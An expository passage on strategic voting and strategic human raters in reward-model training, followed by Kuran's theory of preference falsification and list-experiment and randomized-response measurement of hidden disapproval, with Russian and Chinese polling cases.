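She should vote sincerely if a lottery breaks the tie. If this chairperson breaks it, she should not approve her second choice, because the chairperson won't pick her fourth choice when her third is also in the tie.

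Such cases arise only when a voter has four levels of liking and faces an unusual kind of uncertainty or tie-break. We can therefore usually trust that a tactical voter prefers the candidates she approved to those she rejected, though she may not find the first group good or the second bad.

### Raters who want to steer a language model

People who rate a chatbot's answers for training influence how the model behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes these raters as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their ratings.

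When developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers, they usually pool the raters' choices without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, this method ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to another answer. Awarding points for places in each rater's ranking produces the same order.

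The theorem holds because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. The reward model predicts a higher win rate for an answer with a higher score, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. A small correction that keeps scores from growing too large does not change the order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

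Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and 60% with Z, for an average of 60%. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and 100% with Z, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, although 60 raters like X best.

Those 60 raters have a reason to lie. If 21 of them claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's win rate against Z drops to 79% and its average win rate to 59.5%, so X ranks first. The false claims would also mislead the developer about Z. If the model instead learned from thumbs ratings of single answers, each answer's score would depend on how often people approved it, and raters could change how good an answer must be before they approve it, as approval voters do.

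Even honest comparisons leave out how much an answer matters to a rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Say 80% of its users have high incomes and like an answer 1 point less when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% like it 10 points more. Mentioning the grant raises average liking by 1.2 points, but the answer that mentions it loses the comparison by 80% to 20%. The students who need the information have a strong motive to exaggerate, if they can find a comparison in which exaggeration helps.

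### Training methods that reward honesty

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two existing methods for learning from raters who disagree are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater who misreports could in the worst case reduce the average benefit to almost nothing, even though a very good policy was available. In the paper's example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

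However, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible average utility. They treated the training problem as an election, in which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule can do badly because the other raters may want the opposite, and the second because both options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

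Their own method gives up some generality to avoid this result. It estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer and takes the median across raters. Suppose three raters value brevity at +2, −1 and −2, where negative numbers mean they prefer long answers. The mean is −0.33, so a model trained on the mean writes long answers. The first rater can change that by reporting +4, which raises the mean to +0.33. The median stays at −1 whatever positive number the first rater reports.

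The median also ignores how strongly raters feel, even when they report it honestly. If the first rater's true value were +10, short answers would bring more total benefit, but the median would still favor long ones. The guarantees therefore need additional assumptions, including that the model can adjust its features independently. Under these assumptions, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The bound on the loss compared with the best policy has one part that shrinks as 1/√*k* and another that grows as *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

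*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to avoid exaggeration. It assumes that developers have already estimated what each person wants, and that each decision the model will face is a choice between two options. A vote on each choice is strategyproof if it counts only which side each person is on, for the same reason that Gibbard's theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two options. Letting a randomly drawn person decide is also strategyproof, because that person has no reason to misstate a preference and nobody can affect the draw.

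In the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, the random draw can lose nearly all of the possible welfare. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models. Some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data still did worse than if the model had chosen at random, as some also did when the researchers maximized total welfare.

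They also found that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can be strategyproof. If the model picks each option as often as raters prefer it, it acts on average like a randomly drawn rater, so each rater has a fixed share of influence on every choice. Nobody then gains by lying, provided raters make no mistakes and the mix of questions is the same in training and use. The Borda result concerns a different use of the ratings, in which a system searches for the single highest-scoring answer. This gives raters a reason to push down its closest rival, as the 21 raters did with Y.

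Developers could also pay raters to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them against a right answer. But payment can also motivate people to misreport, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who misreport for money or influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

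### One rater among millions

A single rating among millions almost never changes the result. Laslier grants this, and also that real voters may not reason from such an unlikely event. But the rarity of a decisive vote only makes the choice of ballot less important. It does not change which ballot is best. In the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore in Florida was 537 votes, while 97,421 people there voted for Ralph Nader. Laslier notes that people often called those voters irrational for not having considered a near tie between Bush and Gore.

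A small incentive can be enough to sway an approval voter, because she only has to move her threshold to include or exclude a middling candidate. She doesn't have to claim that she prefers a worse candidate. Endriss quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi's complaint that having several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". A small incentive is less likely to sway a rater comparing two answers, who would have to lie about which she prefers for a tiny chance of changing the outcome.

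There may also be far fewer raters than users, because developers often train on the judgments of a limited group of annotators, and few of those may have rated answers on any one subject. Raters can also act together. In the example with X, Y and Z, about a fifth of the raters were enough to change the winner.

An ordinary user who presses thumbs up, by contrast, usually doesn't know how the developer will combine her rating with others or which rival answers it will affect, so she can't work out how a dishonest rating would help her. Strategic ratings are more likely to come from an organized campaign or from annotators who know the aggregation rule. How often either group rates strategically is unknown, because the theorems show only what raters could gain, and the four datasets record people's choices but not whether they were trying to manipulate the outcome.

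## Preference falsification: approving in public what one rejects in private

A policy can win a show of hands even if hardly anyone in the room wants it. In *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), the economist Timur Kuran modeled how this happens when people vote openly and pressure groups compete for their support. He used the idea to explain unexpected revolutions in a 1989 paper and expanded it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*.

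### What counts as preference falsification

Kuran distinguishes preference falsification, in which a person under social pressure expresses a preference she doesn't hold, from self-censorship, in which she only keeps quiet. For example, an employee falsifies her preference if she votes for a manager's policy she privately opposes, but only censors herself if she skips the vote. An analyst may notice a missing vote, but a false yes looks the same as a sincere one.

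Many lies also fall outside the definition of preference falsification. Someone who keeps bad medical news from a dying patient tells a charitable lie, but isn't hiding a wish of their own. A guest who praises a dinner she disliked is hiding a preference, and this counts as falsification if she fears how the host or the other guests would react.

Knowledge falsification means misrepresenting what one knows, usually to make a false preference believable. An employee who publicly approves a policy she dislikes may tell colleagues that it will save time, although she knows it won't. Written reasons therefore don't always help us check an approval, because the same pressure can distort both.

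The pressure to approve in public can come from friends and colleagues as well as from a government or a boss, and some of it may be imaginary.

### The condition for a false yes

Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* reduces the book to three kinds of utility. Suppose people can declare any position from 0 to 100, and one person wants the group to choose 30. Her intrinsic utility, which comes from the outcome, is highest at 30. Kuran assumes that her expressive utility, which comes from being true to herself, is also highest there. Her reputational utility, which comes from how others treat her, may be highest at 70. She may declare 30, 70 or something in between, depending on how much she cares about each kind of utility.

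A yes-or-no vote rules out the positions in between. Take someone who would reject a proposal if nobody were watching. Saying yes brings her the social payoff *S*. It also costs her *c*, the discomfort of betraying her own view. And if her vote happens to decide the matter, which has probability *p*, she loses *d*, the amount by which she would prefer the proposal to fail. She gives a false yes when

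*S* > *c* + *pd*

In the inequality *L* + *S* + *e* > *T*, the cost *c* + *pd* is the gap between the threshold *T* and her liking *L*.

The office worker with a liking of 4, a threshold of 5 and a social payoff of 2 meets this condition. If hundreds of people vote, her vote almost never decides the result, so the gap of 1 between her liking and her threshold is nearly all discomfort. Suppose instead that she sits on a committee of three, where each of the other two members is equally likely to vote yes or no. They split half the time, and then her vote decides. If the policy failing is worth 4 points more to her than it passing, she loses 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 points by voting yes. That is more than the 2 points she gains, so she votes no.

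Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves the outcome out of people's choice of which camp to support in public, because one person's influence on a whole country is negligible. People weigh only reputation against integrity. The reputational reward for joining a camp grows with the camp's public support, since its members offer one another company, help and a sense of importance. The loss of integrity grows with the distance between what people want and what they say they want.

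Suppose private preferences run from 0, for people who want what the government offers, to 1, for people who want what the opposition offers. People lose 1 point for each 0.1 between their private preference and the position they declare. They gain 5 points if everyone declares support for the same side as they do, and proportionally fewer if only some people do. When 90% of the public back the government, its supporters gain 4.5 points and the opposition's gain 0.5, a difference of 4.

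A person at 0.6 loses 6 points of integrity by backing the government and 4 by backing the opposition. The difference of 2 is smaller than the government's advantage in rewards, so this person backs the government. A person at 0.8 loses 8 points by backing the government and 2 by backing the opposition. That difference of 6 is larger than the advantage in rewards, so this person backs the opposition. If the government's public support fell to 60%, its advantage in rewards would shrink to 1 point, and the person at 0.6 would back the opposition too. If 90% publicly backed the opposition, a person at 0.4 would join them while privately preferring the government.

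An earlier theory of revolution by the economist Gordon Tullock left out integrity, so it implied that everyone would change sides as soon as the opposition offered more. Kuran cites the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 as evidence against this. Many supporters of the Shah, Iran's monarch, joined the opposition as his fall began to look likely, but they did not all switch at once, and some held out at great risk even after he had gone.

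Rasmusen is less sure about integrity. Many people don't care about expressing themselves at all. For them, *c* is zero, so a very small social reward can produce a false yes. Others assert their individuality by being different, so they might reject a proposal they like because everyone else approves it.

Rasmusen also asks whether other people care about a person's real preference or only about the one she declares, since this affects how long the pressure to approve can last. People who want to know her real preference have little reason to reward a yes once they realize that everyone says yes under pressure. But they can keep rewarding a yes that nobody believes if they want only the declaration, which makes the majority look solid.

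### What a secret ballot removes

When nobody can connect a vote with the voter, *S* is zero. The other side of the condition is still positive for a voter who opposes the proposal, so she never gains by falsely voting yes. With three or more options, she may still vote strategically, but only to influence the result.

This result is partly true by definition, because Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In each case, we have to find out whether the voters believe the ballot is secret. Someone who suspects the ballot papers carry hidden numbers still expects others to reward or punish them for their vote. Even a properly run secret vote reveals how everyone voted if the result is unanimous.

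Secrecy solves the problem in the model, but Kuran also asked why a society might not adopt it. One obstacle follows from the model. If people decide openly whether to vote secretly, those who most need secrecy face the same pressure as before, and asking for it may suggest they have something to hide.

Secret elections also reveal less about particular policies than the model's secret ballot does. If every serious candidate takes the same position on a sensitive issue to avoid being shamed, voters who disagree have no one to vote for. Voters also choose a party or candidate with many positions, so a party that opposes a reform may win because of its stand on something else.

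### Working back from public approval

Suppose 80% of people approve a policy publicly, and nobody who privately supports it hides that support. Call private approval *P* and the share of private opponents who approve in public *h*. Public approval is then *P* + *h*(1 − *P*), and solving for private approval gives

*P* = (0.8 − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

| Opponents who approve in public | Private approval |
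|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

If half the opponents falsify their preference, for example, 60 people in 100 privately support the policy, and 20 of the other 40 approve of it in public. All the rows fit the same poll, and we can't tell from the poll which is right. Small errors in *h* also matter more when falsification is common. Raising *h* from 75% to 80% lowers estimated private approval by 20 points.

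If no supporter hides their view, the 20% who reject the policy in public all mean it, so the poll gives a minimum of 20% for private disapproval. But where approval is embarrassing, some supporters will hide their view. If people on both sides may falsify their answers, private approval could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A steady result is just as hard to interpret. Public approval can stay at 80% for years while private approval falls from 80% to zero, as long as the new opponents keep quiet. To tell whether private approval has changed, we need an estimate of *h*. Researchers can get one from methods such as list experiments, in which respondents don't directly state their answer to the sensitive question.

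### How one person can tip the rest

The reward for a public stance depends on how many others take it, so each change of side can cause further changes. Granovetter (1978) modeled this with riots. A rioter is less likely to be caught in a larger crowd, and people differ in how much safety they need before they join. Granovetter called the crowd size at which a person joins that person's threshold. In Kuran's work, a political threshold is the level of public opposition at which a person switches from backing the government to openly opposing it. This differs from the approval threshold *T*, which concerns liking.

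Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and illustrated it with a society of ten people. Each person has a political threshold, the percentage of the society that must publicly oppose the government before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever the others do, so public opposition is 10%. Nobody else joins below 20%, so it stays at 10%.

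If one person's threshold then falls from 20 to 10, perhaps after a bad encounter with an official, that person joins the opposition and brings it to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20 now joins too, bringing it to 30%. The person with a threshold of 30 follows, and so on until everyone except the person with a threshold of 100 publicly opposes the government. Public opposition has gone from 10% to 90%, although the average threshold fell only from 47 to 46.

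The result depends on exactly where the thresholds lie:

| Thresholds | Public opposition starting from zero |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

Even the original ten people could sustain 90% opposition if it got that high, because nine of them have thresholds of 80 or less. The same people with the same private views could therefore give the government 90% public approval or 10%, depending on what had happened before.

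The 1989 paper contains larger examples in which public opposition is zero, so a public poll would find unanimous approval. In one, no change in what people expect of each other can start a revolution. In another, opposition would grow to 80% once people expected it to exceed 50%, and in a third, it would grow to 100% once they expected it to exceed 15%.

In that last example, a fifth of the public privately want the opposition's whole program, but none of them is willing to go first. Kuran concludes that growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. People also have to expect more opposition, or the balance of rewards and punishments has to change. Kuran thinks the governments of France before 1789 and Iran before 1979 helped cause their own fall by easing repression, because open criticism then showed people how many others were unhappy.

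In the 1989 model, the people furthest from the government speak out first, because they find pretending hardest. Michaeli and Spiro, in *The dynamics of revolutions*, model people who can choose how strongly to dissent. In their model, moderates may start a revolution instead, depending on how harshly the regime punishes small and large acts of dissent and how much small and large departures from their convictions bother people. A yes-or-no question about whether people support the government would miss the cautious early dissent of such moderates, who might still answer yes.

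### Can the theory be tested?

Kuran begins his case by noting that revolutions take people by surprise. In a study from September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran adds that as late as that December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for another country to take him in, because his permission to stay in France was due to expire the following April.

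Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, predicted from this that further revolutions would surprise the world. Refuting him would take a theory that accurately predicts revolutions, including when they happen. In the same journal issue, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that good theory and accurate data make prediction possible, and gave his own forecast of the Soviet Union's demise as an example. Jack Goldstone, another scholar of revolutions, thought experts could have foreseen the revolutions of 1989 and blamed their failure partly on a lack of collaboration.

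More surprise revolutions would not show that Kuran's explanation is right, because experts can also miss a revolution when they have poor data or when it depends on an accident that nobody could foresee. Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, argues that even if we knew everyone's preferences and thresholds, we couldn't foresee how people would influence one another. On that view, revolutions would remain surprising even if nobody hid their preferences.

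Sudden tipping doesn't prove preference falsification either. Granovetter's rioters may just be waiting until the crowd is large enough to protect them. Macy and Evtushenko list research that applies related models to audience booing, crime sprees and failed stock offerings. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* describes an experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola in which a committed minority tried to overturn a group's convention. Four dissenters in a group of 20 changed nothing, while five in a group of the same size converted everybody. But people can switch conventions without having secretly disliked the old one.

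To test the theory, we need evidence of private preferences from before the collapse. What people say afterwards is unreliable, because they benefit from exaggerating how early they turned against the old regime. Kuran makes this point himself, but it weakens some of his evidence. He reports that many prominent Iranians joined the Shah's new party in the 1970s while privately resenting it, but his evidence of their resentment comes from accounts given after the revolution.

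Communist governments left better evidence, because they ran confidential opinion surveys for their own use. A Czechoslovak bulletin reminded researchers that its results were not for the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances". The surveys from Eastern Europe found far more doubt about communism than people voiced in public, but also substantial belief in socialist institutions. That belief changed little until 1985 and then collapsed. So the theory is right that people hid discontent, but much of the approval before 1985 seems to have been genuine. The surveys may still understate the discontent, since respondents had reason to doubt that their answers would stay confidential.

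*The Logic of Revolutions*, a survey of research on the subject, attributes the unpredictability of revolutions to the fact that we can't observe key reasons why people join protests. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because if nobody can measure the thresholds, we can always find a set of them that fits what happened. To address this, Rasmusen suggested estimating public and private opinion separately during the crucial weeks of a revolution. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a 2019 paper, turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation, which required making it more precise. A simulation can show which assumptions make cascades rare or common, but not whether real people meet those assumptions.

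*The ever‐shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory* (1998), a review of Kuran's book, calls the case that people falsify their preferences compelling. But it concludes that falsification does not seem widespread enough to show that ordinary people lack the courage democracy needs.

### Is the private preference the true one?

Kuran's work gives a reason for caution about treating a person's private answer as what she really wants, as we have so far. People who hide a preference usually hide their reasons for it too, so others hear only the arguments for the accepted view. Their children may then come to hold that view sincerely. Kuran argues that this happened under communism, where even most dissidents remained committed to some form of socialism until the reforms of the 1980s. After a generation or two, a secret ballot and a show of hands may give the same result, because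 past pressure has changed the liking *L* itself.

When others keep their arguments to themselves, a secret yes is honest but rests on limited knowledge. Every preference has a history, and if we want to know whether someone is pretending, a secret ballot only has to record the preference she has now. If we want to know what she would choose with better information, a secret ballot can show this only if she has also heard the arguments that others have withheld.

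Other people's opinions can also improve a preference. Rasmusen describes a group in a Korean restaurant who let one person, whose judgment they trust, choose the dishes. They may sincerely approve a dish they would not have picked alone. Learning from others raises *L*, while pressure raises *S*, and the two can look identical in public. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people had to match lines of equal length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer in 32% of cases, but this does not show whether they doubted their own eyes or only wanted to fit in. Asking again in private helps to separate the two, because people who changed their minds will repeat the answer, while those who were pretending have no reason to.

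The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should usually vote in public. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, published in 1861, he described the vote as a trust that a citizen holds for everyone, and wanted people to cast it "under the eye and criticism of the public". Mill accepted that secrecy was right where landlords or employers could bully voters. But he believed that this danger had declined in Britain and that voters' own selfishness had become the greater one.

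Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the argument in 1990, in *Unveiling the Vote*. A single secret vote rarely decides an election, so the voter has little reason to think it through. If a policy would cost her $1,000 and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the matter, voting for it costs her a hundredth of a cent on average. She can vote out of loyalty, anger or whim, much as a fan cheers for a team, which is called expressive voting. Even a secret yes may therefore differ from what she would choose if the decision were hers alone. Brennan and Pettit hoped that voters who had to answer to other people would choose what they could defend.

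In the condition for a false yes, advocates of open voting want *S* to make up for a very small *pd*. This helps if voters' neighbors reward careful reasons, but if they reward loyalty, open voting encourages displays of loyalty instead. An audience may even make voting more expressive, since voters can now show others which side they support. Kuran's examples of people publicly backing governments they despised show how badly this can turn out, although Mill would have counted most of them as cases where coercion justifies secrecy.

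Mill also wanted voters to judge what would be best for the country, which is a different question from what they want for themselves. Someone can sincerely think a tax is right and still not want to pay it, so she can approve it in public and reject it in private without lying either time. Openness makes most sense for people who decide on behalf of others, such as members of a parliament, because their voters need to see what they do. It makes much less sense for someone asked whether she liked a meal, a film or a chatbot's answer, because she doesn't have to justify her taste to anyone.

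## How hidden disapproval is measured

Researchers can't measure hidden disapproval by asking people whether they hide it, because anyone who hides disapproval from an interviewer will also deny hiding it. They have therefore designed survey questions that conceal each person's answer but still let them estimate the whole group's approval rate.

### Counting without naming

Political scientists mostly use the list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in a 1984 dissertation. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. The control group sees a list of, for example, four public figures, and each person reports how many they approve of, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same list with the ruler added. Because the split is random, both groups should approve of the same number of the original four figures on average, so the difference between their average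 counts estimates the share of people who approve of the ruler.

Suppose the control group averages 2.10 and the treatment group 2.75. The difference is 0.65, so an estimated 65% approve of the ruler. If 85% say they approve when asked directly, the gap is 20 points. Assuming that no supporters hide their view, 20 of every 35 private opponents, or about 57%, say in public that they approve.

The answers about the other four figures add noise to this estimate. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 12 points, so private approval could plausibly be from 53% to 77%. The share of opponents who falsify their preference could then be from about 35% to 68%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points.

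The subtraction also rests on two assumptions. The first is that adding the ruler to the list doesn't change how people count the other figures. Researchers call a violation of this assumption a design effect. For example, a popular president might make minor politicians look worse by comparison, so people count fewer of them. The second assumption, known as "no liars", is that people count the ruler if and only if they approve of him.

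Researchers can partly check for design effects, because adding a name should never lower a person's count or raise it by more than one. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reports that 160 of 166 list experiments passed a test based on this rule. But a design effect can occur without breaking the rule, so an experiment can pass the test and still have one.

The "no liars" assumption is most likely to fail among people who approve of nobody on the list. In the treatment group, their honest answer is zero, which reveals that they disapprove of the ruler, so those who are afraid may say "one" instead. Researchers call this a floor effect and try to prevent it by choosing the other names so that few people will reject them all, for example by including politicians from opposite camps.

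### Hiding the answer with a random card

Stanley Warner published an older method, randomized response, in 1965. Each respondent draws a card that the interviewer can't see. A fraction *p* of the cards read "I approve of the president", and the rest read "I do not approve of the president". The respondent says only whether the statement on the card is true or false.

If a share *π* of people approve, "true" comes from approvers who drew the first kind of card and from everyone else who drew the second kind. The expected share of "true" answers is therefore

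*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

Solving for the approval rate gives Warner's formula:

*π* = (*λ* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose seven cards in ten say "I approve", the other three say "I do not approve", and 560 of 1,000 respondents answer "true". Estimated approval is then (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 65%. The margin of error is 7.7 points, compared with 3 points if the same people had answered a direct question honestly.

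The cards only partly hide a respondent's opinion. Someone who knows that 35% of the population disapproves, and hears a respondent say "false", should raise the probability that this respondent disapproves from 35% to 56%. Mixing the two kinds of card more evenly hides opinions better but makes the estimate noisier, and with equal numbers of each, the answers carry no information about approval.

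A cautious respondent may ignore the card and say "true", since that answer more often comes from an approver. If a random tenth of the respondents did so in this example, the share of "true" answers would rise from 56% to 60.4%. The formula would then give 76% approval instead of 65%, because dividing by 0.40 magnifies the effect of small departures from the rules.

### Is Putin as popular as the polls suggest?

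Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used list experiments to study support for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, ran them in January and March 2015 in face-to-face surveys of about 1,600 people each. One list named three party leaders at the time, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The other named Joseph Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev and Boris Yeltsin. The treatment groups saw the same lists with Putin's name added.

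In the January experiment that listed party leaders, the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average. The treatment group, whose list also included Putin, supported 1.92, which implies 81% support for him. The four experiments gave estimates of 79% to 81%, while direct questions gave 86% and 88%. The journal article *Is Putin’s popularity real?* (2016) concluded that his ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

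The PONARS Eurasia memo *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* discusses possible floor effects, in which people who support nobody on the list are afraid to say so. In January, 33% of the people who saw Putin listed with historical leaders said they supported exactly one person on the list, as did 37% of those who saw him listed with party leaders. If all of them actually supported nobody, Putin's support would fall to 47% and 44%, respectively. That is very unlikely, because when asked directly, 20% of respondents supported Putin but none of the three historical leaders, and 27% supported him but none of the three party leaders. But fear could have affected those answers too, so they don't rule it out.

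To look for errors in the opposite direction, the team ran placebo experiments, which replace the sensitive item with one that people have little reason to lie about. They found 60% support for the Cuban leader Fidel Castro with a direct question but only 51% with a list, a gap about as large as the one for Putin. When they asked instead whether people were over 55, both methods gave about 28%, so the problem seemed specific to lists of politicians.

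People undercount the items on a list, which the researchers call artificial deflation. In the March experiment with the party leaders, people in the control group supported an average of 1.28 of the three leaders when asked about each separately, but reported only 1.13 when given the list. Their list didn't include Putin, so fear of opposing him can't explain the difference. The undercount is about 0.05 per name, so if people in the treatment group undercount Putin at the same rate, his estimated support is about 5 points too low.

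The problem was larger when the team returned to the question. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, report surveys from late 2020 to June 2022 that added Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The table shows a selection of results, with two estimates where the team used two lists:

| Survey | Person | Support, direct question | Support, list experiment |
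|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79%, 81% |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| February 2021 | Navalny | 20% | 15%, 21% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46%, 48% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55%, 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23%, 40% |

The gap for Brezhnev, a placebo who died in 1982, was as large as the gap for Putin, so Putin's gap does not by itself show that a fifth or more of Russians were falsely claiming to support him. In June 2022, lists of politicians produced a gap of 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, another placebo. Lists that mixed the politician with statements about respondents' own lives, such as being satisfied with their income, produced gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

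If deflation affects the estimates for both men equally, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points of falsification with the first kind of list and −2 with the second. Each result has a margin of error of roughly 12 or 13 points, so the data are consistent with either no falsification or a good deal of it.

Deflation may not affect all politicians equally. Careless respondents who pick a number at random would pull every estimate towards 50%, lowering those for popular figures and raising those for unpopular ones. Random answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Castro's estimate dropped well below 50% and Grudinin's moved away from it. Navalny's results are also hard to explain, since his direct and list estimates are almost the same. He had just been arrested, so some of his supporters may have denied supporting him when asked directly, while deflation lowered the list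 estimate by a similar amount.

Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. If falsification explained the whole gap, Russians would have to have hidden their views of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin but not of Navalny. The researchers are more confident about changes over time, because a constant error cancels out. By June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support had risen by about 15 points from June 2021 in both the direct question and the lists of politicians. Levada's direct polls still found 85–87% approval in 2024, according to the Russian news outlet IStories (2024).

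### Trust in the Chinese government

List experiments in China have given very different estimates of how much people overstate their trust in the central government. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) cites a nationally representative, face-to-face survey from 2012–13 that found an overstatement of 4 points, and two online surveys that found 25 and 28 points.

Nicholson and Huang ran their own online survey of 1,602 people in the spring of 2018. The control group reported how many of four groups they trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Other respondents also had the central or the local government on their list. After weighting the sample to resemble Chinese internet users, Nicholson and Huang estimated from the lists that 76.7% trusted the central government, while 90.4% said they did when asked directly. For local government, the figures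 were 67% and 72.3%. The margins of error on the list estimates were about 20 points, so the direct answers could still be accurate.

The same survey found a wider gap on a more sensitive subject. China had just removed the term limit on its presidency, allowing Xi Jinping to stay in office indefinitely. Of those who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported the change. The list experiment put support at 37% in that group and at 44% among the 464 people who had said they neither supported nor opposed it. This suggests that a neutral answer often hid opposition, although the margin of error was again large.

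In two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, around 94% supported Xi's leadership when asked directly. The estimate was 65% to 70% when respondents only counted how many statements on a list they agreed with. Agreement that China's system of government is best for the country was 85% to 89% with the direct question and just over 50% with the list. True support would be lower still if some respondents feared online surveillance even when giving a count. It would be higher than the list estimates if respondents undercounted for reasons other than hiding their views, which is called deflation. In Russia, the gaps for Castro were as large as 31 points, even though respondents had little apparent reason to lie about him. Gaps of this size therefore don't prove falsification by themselves.

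A much larger sample reduces the noise. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) analyzed a 2015 list experiment in which 12,156 people said how many groups they trusted from a list of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. For some participants, the list also included county or district officials. An estimated 23.4% trusted the officials, plus or minus 5 points. In a separate survey a year earlier, 14,368 people in the same prefectures rated such officials from 0 to 10, and 37.8% gave them a 6 or higher.

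Part of that 14-point gap may come from how high a rating people require before they call it trust, rather than from lying. Someone who rates officials 6 out of 10 may not consider that trust, and so may honestly leave them out of her count. The two surveys also had different respondents and took place in different years.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether false answers distort conclusions about why people trust officials. When asked directly, people who had health insurance or a pension reported more trust in officials, which suggested that welfare programs win support. This link disappeared in the list data. One explanation is that people who benefit from the programs are also more likely to exaggerate their trust. If so, false answers affect the overall level of approval and can also make a policy look popular with the people it serves when it isn't.

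### How large the gap is on other subjects

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments, run up to the end of 2017, that had a direct question for comparison and a topic on which researchers expected people to misreport. They estimated the average gap for several subjects. A positive number means that the direct question gave the higher figure:

| Subject | Expected error in direct answers | Average gap, in points | Experiments |
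|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | +14 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Too low | −8 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Too low | −8 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too high | +7 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +4 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too low | −1 | 16 |

The gaps for prejudice and for voting could be due to chance. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find so little sign that people hide their prejudices. Either respondents mean what they say about race and religion, or the list doesn't make them feel safe enough to say otherwise. The gap for support of authoritarian regimes varies a lot between studies. Blair and colleagues estimate that the true gap would be between 5 and 24 points in half of such studies.

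The Russian placebos suggest that deflation may account for part of the 14 points, since it produces a positive gap even when nobody lies. But deflation can't explain the negative gaps for vote buying and opposition to authoritarian regimes, because it lowers the list figure, and in those cases the list figure was the higher one. People do seem to hide these things, and may hide them more often than the table suggests.

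### When people have a reason to hide

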